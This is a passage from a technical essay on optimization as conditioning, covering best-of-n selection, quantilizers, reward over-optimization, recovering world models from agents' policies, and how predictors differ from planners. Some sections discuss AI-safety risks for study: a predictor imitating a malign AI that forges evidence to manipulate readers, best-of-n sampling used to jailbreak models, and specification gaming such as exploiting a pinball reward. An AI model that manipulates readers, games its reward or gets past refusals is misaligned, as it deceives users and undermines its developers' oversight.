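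Later work samples from the same target with different samplers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, rewrites from positions where the model is uncertain about the next token, since these are more likely to be real decision points. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates its rewriting on uncertain positions. It describes a different approach by Ji and colleagues, who split the sharpened probability of a token into its low-temperature weight and a factor for the quality of what can follow. They estimate this factor from trial continuations, so they do not need to rewrite the text repeatedly. In the example, the factor is 1 for the first opening and 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125 for the second.

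### What a sampler has to know

A sampler that adds one token at a time and never goes back must account for where each token leads. If the sampler is exact, dividing its probability for a token by the original model's gives the ratio of ψ after the token to ψ before it. Comparing the two models therefore shows which tokens make the condition more likely, and by how much. Planners use the same kind of information, although ψ depends on how the original model would continue, not on the best possible continuation.

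Other samplers reach the same distribution without this knowledge. Rejection sampling writes complete texts with the original model and discards those that fail the condition. It is exact and makes no forecast, but if one text in 100,000 meets the condition, it needs 100,000 attempts on average. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm repeatedly revises a complete text instead of forecasting. The identity determines the target distribution but not how a method samples from it. Speed is better evidence of foresight than matching the distribution, because a system that reliably writes such rare texts in a single pass must somehow distinguish the beginnings that lead to them.

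## Conditioning on improbable outcomes as a measure and limit of optimization

The probability of a condition determines exactly how far conditioning on it moves a distribution. If an event E has probability p, conditioning on E gives every outcome outside it a probability of zero and divides the probability of every outcome inside it by p. For each outcome that remains, the logarithm of the new probability over the old is −log p. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence, so

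KL(conditioned‖original) = −log p(E).

This is the surprisal of E. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. No other way of guaranteeing E costs less, because any distribution q that makes E certain satisfies

KL(q‖original) = −log p(E) + KL(q‖conditioned),

and the last term cannot be negative.

The commuter catches her train on 65% of mornings, so catching it has a surprisal of 0.62 bits. When we condition on that outcome, her choice of vehicle accounts for only 0.04 of those bits. The weather accounts for another 0.07, and the other 0.51 come from whatever else determined whether she reached the platform in time. Surprisal is therefore an upper limit on how much a condition changes a policy, and much of it can reflect luck instead.

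### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a closely related quantity in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He divides the number of possible outcomes that an agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved by the number of all possible outcomes. The negative base-2 logarithm of this fraction is the agent's optimization power in bits. For example, an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of all possible outcomes scores at least 10 bits.

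Opening the padlock described earlier, which has 15 two-way switches, scores 15 bits if all 32,768 settings are equally likely by default. If the player already knows the ten fixed digits, a random guess at the other five has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding, so opening the lock scores only 5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such proposals, makes the score's dependence on the default explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

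The score also cannot separate skill from luck in a single case. If 1,024 people choose at random, on average one of them will score 10 bits or more.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, counts bits differently, defining optimization as reducing the number of bits needed to represent a system's state in a particular encoding. He shows that this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. For example, if each of the commuter's three routes has a probability proportional to 2 raised to the number of minutes she has to spare, the towpath, the High Street and the hill get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. An ideal code describes an outcome of probability p in −log₂ p bits, so the routes take 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. Each extra minute to spare shortens the description by one bit, so the policy with the shortest expected description also has the highest expected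 return.

As with optimality variables, the result depends on the units of utility. With utility in seconds, each minute gained would save 60 bits, although the towpath would be no harder to find. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes and their default probabilities, so it matches surprisal more closely.

### Choosing the best of n

Developers often optimize a language model's answers by drawing n of them and keeping the one with the highest score. If no two answers tie, we can replace each score with its rank u, spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The highest of n ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

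KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log u for the highest rank is −1/n. For n = 1,024 this is 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits. Conditioning on the top 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. Best-of-n costs less because it does not guarantee a result that good: the best of 1,024 answers falls in the top 1/1,024 only 63% of the time.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model is an upper bound, though many researchers have used it as if it were always exact. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Always choosing the better one gives a divergence of 1 bit, so the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when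 n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, because the model then rarely produces the same answer twice in n samples. This condition is plausible for essays but not for yes-or-no questions.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor used the idea of limited optimization to design an agent called a quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, summarized the design in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a careful person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. This is the same as conditioning on the action being in the top q, an event with probability q, so the amount of optimization is −log q.

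Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. An action in the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q, and an action below it has Q(a) = 0. (An action that straddles the boundary falls in between.) Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution. This bound holds for any harm, including those that nobody thought to put in the utility function.

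With q = 0.001, the quantilizer applies about 10 bits of optimization pressure and can multiply harm by at most 1,000. If one trusted plan in 10 million leads to disaster, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one per decision. If one in 2,000 does, the limit is 50%. Once one in 1,000 does, the limit is 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The worst case occurs when all the disastrous plans have high expected utility, which is plausible if the utility function doesn't account for the harm.

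According to MIRI, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. One objection to agents that merely look for a good enough plan is that building a ruthless maximizer would be good enough. Quantilizing limits this risk because it selects such a plan at most 1/q times as often as sampling from the trusted distribution would.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee fails. He divides an action's true value into an explicit part, which the agent can see, and an implicit part, which it can't. The guarantee requires an upper limit on the implicit part. For example, suppose half of the trusted plans have an implicit value of 100 and the other half have −100, for an average of zero. If the harmful plans have the higher explicit values, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only those and gets an implicit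 value of −100 every time. Carey proves that when implicit value has no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three games with misleading rewards. In pinball, for instance, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score points indefinitely. Quantilizers achieved better true performance than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee. Limited data may be part of the difficulty, since the top 1% of the 3,835 hopping episodes is only about 38 episodes.

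### Many small steps

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in a row, each time taking an action that a trusted person in its position would take 1% of the time. Each action represents only 6.6 bits of optimization and may look unremarkable, but the whole sequence has a probability of 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, or 66 bits. The limit on harm is then 10²⁰ times the trusted level, which is too high to offer any protection.

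To keep the factor at 1,000 for the whole sequence, each of the ten steps could have a factor of only 1,000^(1/10), or about 2, so the agent would have to choose at random from the better half of its options every time. It could instead quantilize once over complete policies, which preserves the original bound but requires a trusted distribution over them.

### When apparent successes are faults

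Any program that selects for success relies on a signal of it, such as a score, a sensor reading or an entry in a log. Suppose real success has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and always produces the signal, while a fault produces the same signal with a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then

P(real success | signal) = 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1%.

The other 99% of apparent successes are faults. The fault rate hardly matters when success is common, but it dominates when success is rare:

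| Probability of real success | Share of signals that are faults |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% |

If the commuter searches her log for a morning when she got from her door to the platform in two minutes, she will mostly find mornings when she wrote down the wrong time. She could check the log against the station's cameras. If the cameras also err once in 10,000 mornings, independently of her log, both will be wrong once in 100 million mornings, and 99% of the two-minute mornings that pass both checks will be real. The second check adds nothing if the same fault causes the errors in both records.

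### Asking a predictor for something improbable

Hubinger and colleagues base a safety argument on this kind of inference in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of the text that would appear in its training data. When a user gives it the start of a document, the model has to infer what kind of world would contain that document.

In one test, GPT-3.5 received the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and produced a general article explaining that no single solution exists, probably because most articles with that title would do the same. When the document was labeled a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution.

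A more dangerous explanation for an impressive document, which worries Hubinger and colleagues, is that a malign superintelligent AI wrote it to manipulate its readers. A model that favors this explanation will write what it predicts such an AI would write. If the AI could forge any evidence, the evidence would have a probability near 1 under that explanation. Its overall probability then can't fall much below the probability that such an AI exists, however unlikely people were to produce it. If the model assigns a probability of 10⁻⁴ to such an AI and 10⁻⁶ to a human solution, the earlier calculation applies, and 99% of the model's answers will imitate the AI. Adding endorsements and news reports to the prompt doesn't help, because the AI could have forged those too.

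The floor rises as AI improves. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a machine. Users can add conditions that make advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. This reduces the chance that someone builds a malign AI later, but it can't reduce the overall chance of a malign AI below the chance that one already exists.

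Feeding the model's answers back into it makes the problem worse, because a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Running many short predictions in parallel avoids this compounding. But if each run has an independent probability p of imitating a malign AI, it takes 1/p runs on average to get one that does.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest trying increasingly improbable conditions and stopping when the answers no longer improve, because going further adds risk without adding ability. A Decision Transformer suits this approach because the user can request a moderately high return, which they compare to quantilizing. However, a careless user can also request a return far beyond anything in the data.

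They also raise two objections to their own argument. The model might infer from an advanced result that the whole field is more advanced, which would make the result less strange. And a malign AI wouldn't know exactly which evidence users would put in their prompts. If it could match that evidence only once in a thousand times, the floor in the example would drop to 10⁻⁷, and a human author would again be the more likely explanation, with a probability of 91%.

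Harmless explanations are also possible, including jokes, fiction and evasive articles like the one GPT-3.5 wrote. These make the answer useless, but they also reduce the share of answers that imitate a malign AI. The argument also assumes that the model is a calibrated predictor. After reinforcement learning, models often repeat a few high-scoring answers, which exact conditioning would not produce. So the argument is a reason for caution about extreme requests, but the size of the risk depends on probabilities inside the model that are hard to measure.

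### Proxy rewards and distance from the original model

Developers usually train with a reward that is a proxy for what they want. To see how faults in a proxy interact with best-of-n, suppose one answer in 10,000 is broken but the proxy rates it above every good answer. Let a broken answer be worth 0 and any other answer its rank between 0 and 1.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | Average rank by proxy | Average true value |
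|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2.6 bits | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 5.2 bits | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 1,024 | 8.6 bits | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 bits | 0.9999 | 0.37 |

The true value rises until n is about 100 and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call this decline over-optimization. If only one answer in a million were broken, the true value would rise until n was about 1,000.

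According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) found that using a larger language model mainly raised the true reward from which optimization started. The models tested are several generations old, but the result fits the view of training as reweighting a prior.

Later work gives more encouraging figures for best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues (2025) prove that the chosen answer can beat a single random answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 94% at n = 16, so most of the possible gain comes at small n. They conclude that fewer than 1,000 draws can achieve very good trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence, and cite experiments in which best-of-n achieved better trade-offs than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. However, a win rate judged by the proxy cannot reveal over-optimization. In the table, the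 average rank by proxy is also the win rate, and it is highest where the answers are worst.

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent the problem if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Kwa and colleagues analyzed this case in 2024. For example, if the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t², an overrating of more than a million has a probability of 10⁻¹², or a surprisal of about 40 bits. A policy that produces such an answer once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the original model, has a KL divergence of at most 40/1,000 = 0.04 bits. Yet its average proxy reward rises by about 1,000 or more, with no improvement in the answers. If the policy instead produced answers overrated by more than a billion at the same rate, the gain would be 1,000 times larger, and the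 bound on the KL divergence would rise by only 0.02 bits.

The KL penalty works much better when errors have a light tail, such as a probability of e⁻ᵗ for an error of size t. The surprisal of an error then grows in proportion to its size, so each further gain in proxy reward brings a matching increase in the penalty.

A quantilizer with q = 0.001 resists the heavy-tailed error because it can raise the probability of such an answer only from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹. The policy in the example raises it to 10⁻³. The difference is that a quantilizer limits the largest ratio between new and old probabilities, whereas KL divergence limits only the average logarithm of that ratio. (The chi-squared limit behind success conditioning falls between them.)

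### Whether bits measure danger

For exact conditioning, the number of bits limits how much any harm can grow. The event "harm and E" is no more probable than harm alone, so

P(harm | E) ≤ P(harm) / p(E).

Ten bits of optimization can therefore multiply the probability of harm by at most 1,024. Best-of-n has the same limit at n = 1,024, by the bound given earlier for selecting among sampled plans. The actual effect depends on the original distribution and the condition. For example, choosing the tastiest of 1,024 recipes is harmless if none of them is poisonous.

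Attackers also use best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that use it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 1,000 attempts, 1,024 attempts will produce at least one 64% of the time. If it does so once in a billion attempts, the same procedure has about a one in a million chance of producing one.

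A 10-bit limit on KL divergence offers much weaker protection than conditioning on a 10-bit event. Suppose a harm starts with a probability of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. Conditioning on a 10-bit event can raise it to at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Because KL divergence is an average over outcomes, a policy within the 10-bit limit can raise it to more than one in three by concentrating the change on the harmful outcome and leaving the relative probabilities of other outcomes nearly unchanged.

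The number of bits also depends on the starting distribution. If each round of training starts from the previous round's policy, as in maximum a posteriori policy optimization, ten rounds of conditioning on a 1% event count as 6.6 bits each, but their combined effect could be 66 bits measured from the original model. The bound is useful only if developers count from a distribution whose rate of harm they know, and low rates are difficult to establish by testing. If 100,000 random samples contain no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, and ten bits of conditioning could raise that to 3%.

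## Recovering a world model from a competent policy

A list of the best turn at every junction for every destination does not determine the map of a town. If a road is never on the best route to anywhere, the list never includes it, so it could lead almost anywhere. Adding the best turns for instructions that require taking that road can reveal where it leads. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent follows enough instructions of this kind well, its policy determines the transition probabilities of its environment.

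They present the result as the missing side of a triangle:

| Given | Find | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goal | World model | Richens and colleagues' algorithm |

Inverse reinforcement learning fully determines the rewards only if the observer knows the optimal policy in several environments. Similarly, recovering the world model requires the agent's policy for several goals. The recovery result concerns what information a policy contains, which is only one of the three senses in which prediction and planning might be interchangeable.

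### The bound

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

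Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent. For every goal of depth n or less, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.5, this agent must succeed at least 30% of the time. The policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P that is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

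| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

The third agent may succeed only 1% as often as the best one, yet its policy reveals as much as the policy of a flawless agent limited to depth 51. In the last row, an error of 0.02 is twice the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard while treating a 1% event as impossible. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from a capable agent and using it to check the safety of the agent's plans. This weakness limits that use, because such a check most needs to predict rare accidents.

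### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose someone wants to learn from the commuter how often the barrier at the level crossing is up. The true figure is 20%. The questioner gives her a goal with two alternatives:

- ring her bell, then visit the crossing 25 times and find the barrier up at most k times;
- switch on her light, then visit the crossing 25 times and find the barrier up more than k times.

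Her first action shows which alternative she is pursuing. The questioner repeats the offer with different values of k.

| k | Chance of "at most k" | Chance of "more than k" | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.77 | light |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.58 | light |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | bell |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.22 | bell |

A perfect agent switches from the light to the bell at k = 5. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k and divides by the number of visits, which gives an estimate of 4.5/25 = 0.18. An agent with δ = 0.5 may pick an alternative that is only half as likely as the other, so it can switch anywhere from k = 4 to k = 6, and the estimate can fall between 0.14 and 0.22.

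Each visit counts as two subgoals, one for using the crossing and one for the outcome, so 25 visits plus the opening signal make a goal of depth 51. If each offer halves the remaining range of k, the questioner needs about five offers. The questioner never has to watch her make the visits. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

An agent has to forecast the barrier to choose well between the two counts, so no agent can do well at these goals unless the probability affects its choices. Rare events are hard to recover with this test because, with 25 visits, the best choices are the same for every probability below about 2.7%.

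### Agents that care only about the next step

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need to contain such a model. Suppose the commuter wants to find the barrier up on her next visit and can walk or cycle to the crossing. If how she travels doesn't affect the barrier, both choices are optimal whether the barrier is up 20% or 90% of the time, so she doesn't need to know how often it is up.

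Richens and colleagues' second theorem generalizes this example. Any list of best actions for immediate goals is also optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects. In that world, any given transition can have any probability from 0 to 1, so the list puts no limits on that probability. The list can still show how actions compare, since picking one over another implies that it is at least as likely to achieve the goal. Longer goals that set repeated successes against repeated failures turn such comparisons into numerical estimates of the probability.

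### Testing agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior. At every amount of experience and every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them.

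The experiment used a simpler algorithm that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For the level crossing, the agent might choose between 25 visits in a row with the barrier down and k visits in a row with it up. A perfect agent prefers the first once k reaches 4, which gives an estimate of 0.20. The table shows the average error over all transitions.

| Goal depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
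|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The algorithm worked well for experienced agents even though they sometimes failed completely. Asking about longer goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, probably because their beliefs were wrong and longer goals only measured those beliefs more precisely.

However, every agent in the experiment learned an explicit world model and planned with it. The algorithm recovered the information from their choices alone, but the experiment does not test whether the method works on a network trained without such a model. That case matters most for the claim that there is no "model-free" route to general competence.

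### Randomized policies and hidden states

The original proof covers only deterministic agents that see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, with some trade-offs.

For randomized policies, δ must be below one half, because an agent that always tosses a coin between the two alternatives already achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choices carry no information. The guarantee is also looser. At P = 0.5 and depth 51, the largest error is 0.18 with no failures, compared with 0.10 for a deterministic agent.

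The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make the required visits, without knowing when it has done so. No other strategy has a better chance of success. The agent needs knowledge only for its first action, when it commits itself to one of the alternatives.

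Cifuentes points out that an agent judged by what it can observe would not need this knowledge. If everything looks the same to the agent, every policy does equally well at goals about appearances. Penalizing slow agents could also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. The theorem therefore covers a different kind of partial observation from the one a robot with a poor camera usually faces.

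Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The goal "at most 5 of 25 visits" accepts 68,406 different sequences. Goals that accept only two sequences, like those in Richens and colleagues' experiment, still determine the probabilities with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n. This weakens the objection that the theorem requires competence at absurdly complicated tasks, although the sequences are still long and repetitive.

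### How much competence is realistic

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to assuming one failure rate for all goals. They prove that if an agent's choices depend only on the goal and the current state, and the agent is not optimal, its success rate relative to the optimum eventually falls below any fixed level as goals get deeper. Small shortfalls can multiply. For example, an agent with 99% of the optimal success rate at each of 69 independent stages has less than half the optimal success rate for the whole sequence.

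This undercuts a consequence that Richens and colleagues draw from the bound, that even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned a very accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. For the agents that Lu and colleagues consider, the failure rate cannot stay fixed while the depth grows without limit. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' proof, which fixes a maximum depth and needs competence at only a small set of goals.

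Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. In their grid-world example at a depth of 100, their error bound is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original. They also placed tasks in a maze with 625 states. The agent took nearly optimal routes when a key and a door were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at uncertified ones.

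Deciding whether an agent passes the certification requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it. The certification can therefore identify where an agent's knowledge is sound only where the auditor already has a simulator or reliable data. Without these, an observer who assumes the agent is competent could recover a false model of the world. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model in which the same behavior counts as competent.

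### Information without a mechanism

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, suppose a planner works out the best action for every history and every goal up to depth 51, stores the actions in a lookup table and is then switched off. The table contains the transition probabilities in the theorem's sense, because the extraction algorithm would recover them. But an agent using the table only looks up actions, without predicting the next state or comparing two actions.

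Such a table would be far too large for any interesting environment. A network that handles new goals after training on a few must compress the information somehow, and an internal model is one plausible way to do it. This argument is about efficiency and doesn't follow from the theorem. Finding out which mechanism a network uses requires looking inside it, for example by changing an internal representation of the state and checking whether the agent's actions change to match. Looking inside can also reveal knowledge that the extraction misses when an agent predicts well but plans badly.

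The recovered model is also incomplete as a causal model, because it gives the effects of actions but not the causal relations between variables that change at the same time. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in one environment without knowing which of two such variables influences the other. Earlier, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment.

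### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model dates back to at least 1970. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that their structures match. According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

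Richens and colleagues don't think Conant and Ashby's theorem shows that a good regulator needs a world model. On their reading, it shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby count that policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state of the system. But the policy can assign the same action to every state. A commuter who always catches her train by leaving home an hour early every day may know nothing about the traffic, but her departure time would still count as a model of it.

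In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says the paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper, because they suggest model-making in the ordinary sense of reconstructing a system. Later work has relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions. For example, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows chance to affect the outcome after the regulator has acted. This change makes the theorem apply more widely, but it does not alone rule out a constant policy.

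*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the notion of a model with beliefs that an observer can attribute to an agent. In a deterministic system, an agent is a good regulator if, from suitable starting conditions, it keeps itself and its environment within a chosen set of acceptable states. The paper proves that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as sensory input arrives. The proof requires no further assumptions, but the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who decides which states are acceptable. They can also be trivial, as when an observer credits the early commuter with the belief that the traffic might be in any state.

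Richens and colleagues get a stronger conclusion because they require competence at many goals. Leaving an hour early works for one goal, but no constant policy can choose correctly between "at most k" and "more than k" for every k. The policy's choice has to change at a value of k set by the environment, and that value reveals the probability.

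## What still separates a predictor from a planner

A lookup table of best actions contains a world model but never predicts anything, so we can't tell whether a system plans just from the information it contains. Comparing different uses of the same trained model helps distinguish a predictor from a planner.

### One model, four uses

Suppose a sequence model has learned the commuter's log from a period when she took the High Street and the level-crossing road equally often. As before, the High Street always leaves her one minute to spare, while the level-crossing road leaves her three minutes on 20% of mornings and none on the rest.

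1. Someone asks the model which road she will take tomorrow. It gives each road 50%, which is correct as long as she keeps to her habits.
2. Someone asks which road she took on mornings when she had at least a minute to spare. The model gives the High Street 83%. The network's weights are the same as before and so are her mornings. Only the question has changed.
3. Every morning, a program samples a road from the second answer, and she takes it. The weights are still the same, but her mornings are not. She now averages 0.93 minutes to spare instead of 0.80, and the plain forecast of 50% has become wrong. The model also takes it for granted that she will have a minute to spare, which happens on only 87% of mornings.
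4. Developers retrain the model on the new mornings, and the cycle of conditioning, acting and retraining repeats. Now the weights change too. After three rounds, the plain forecast gives the High Street 99%, so a user who asks only what she will do tomorrow gets the plan.

In every use, the barrier is up on one morning in five and the network learns only to predict the log, but the location of the goal changes. In the second and third uses, the goal is part of the question, so the user can delete it and get the 50% forecast back. After the fourth, the goal is in the weights, and the user can't remove it by editing the question.

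### A goal that the user can swap

On one view, a planner is a predictor plus a separate goal that the user can change without retraining anything. The robot controller V-JEPA 2-AC fits this description well. Its video encoder learned by predicting hidden parts of more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). *V-JEPA 2* (2025) froze this encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how the encoded scene changes when a robot arm moves. The robot video included failures and had no labels for task or success.

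The planner is a separate program. A user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner then works as follows:

1. It samples sequences of arm movements from bell curves.
2. It runs each sequence through the world model and keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal picture.
3. It fits new bell curves to the sequences it kept, and repeats the process several times.
4. The arm carries out the first movement of the average sequence, and planning starts again.

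In three reaching tasks, the arm came within 4 cm of its target. Its behavior changes as soon as it is given a new picture. The network only predicts the results of movements, so choosing a movement also requires a picture and a planner.

In fused systems, the predictor can't be separated from the planner this way. A Decision Transformer still outputs actions when nobody specifies a return, because it learned the behavior in its training log along with everything else. So does a world action model that can generate actions directly. Zhu mentions recent studies that use general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra to control robots, with one network both supplying knowledge of the world and selecting actions.

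A swappable goal is nevertheless a poor test of planning. Octo, a robot policy fine-tuned on the same recordings as V-JEPA 2-AC for comparison, using hindsight relabeling, also accepts a goal picture, but it outputs movements directly without comparing alternatives. A thermostat also has an adjustable goal, but it predicts nothing. Conversely, the commuter's retrained model pursues a goal but has no input for one.

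A separate planner also conditions on success. V-JEPA 2-AC plans with the cross-entropy method, which *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) treats as a form of control as inference. In that treatment, the optimality variable is "yes" when the return exceeds a threshold. V-JEPA 2-AC differs from a fused model mainly in its prior, since it starts from random movements, whereas a model of the commuter's log starts from what she usually does.

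### Search at run time

Searching for an action at the moment of decision seems closer to what people usually mean by planning. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls this direct optimization and distinguishes it from amortized optimization. A direct optimizer works out a new answer for each situation, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved examples to go straight from the situation to an answer.

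With unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer finds the best solution, while the amortized one reproduces the distribution of solutions that its data support. More computation would make the 83% figure from the commuter's model more exact, but not higher. A planner with the same knowledge of the roads would choose the High Street every time.

Millidge concludes that the two kinds of optimizer need different safety work. More search can take a direct optimizer arbitrarily far from its previous behavior, so its safety depends almost entirely on its reward function. An amortized optimizer tends to stay near its data, so its safety also depends on the choice of data. If dangerous behavior is improbable given the data, a more accurate model should also be safer.

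Search also exposes errors that might never show up when a model forecasts normal scenes. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) built a planner that follows the gradients of a learned visual world model. They found that slightly altering a state far from the goal could make the model predict arrival in one step, without any movement. Their planner therefore mostly ignores the gradients with respect to states and uses those with respect to actions.

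Many systems fall between the two categories. AlphaGo searches over moves, using trained networks to suggest them and evaluate positions. A trajectory diffusion model amortizes much of the planning, but guidance still adjusts each new plan toward a goal. For this reason, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a forum post recommending the essay, treats direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum.

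It is also hard to tell a predictor from a planner from the outside, because training an amortized network could produce a search inside it. Millidge thought that a network with a fixed number of layers and no loops would struggle to run a powerful search in a single pass, but that a language model could spread a search over many passes by writing text and reading it back. Zhu now says that language models can use extra computation to explore alternative strategies.

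### Carrying out the answer

For Karnofsky, Google Maps differs from a driverless car that follows the same route because the car executes the route itself. Mathematical equivalences between prediction and control can't remove this difference, because they concern how to calculate an action, not whether the system or a person carries it out.

In the third use of the commuter's model, the program only displays a road, so it is a tool on this account. But she always takes that road, so her mornings are the same as they would be if the program steered the bicycle. The tool is safer than the car only to the extent that she might refuse its answer, which requires time to consider it and some ability to recognize a bad one. Carrying out an action also doesn't show that a system plans, since a thermostat switches on a heater without comparing alternatives.

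### Whether behavior would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse is in the middle of three icy squares, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and slips the other way the other 25%, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, a mouse that knew this would choose left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it reduces the flow.

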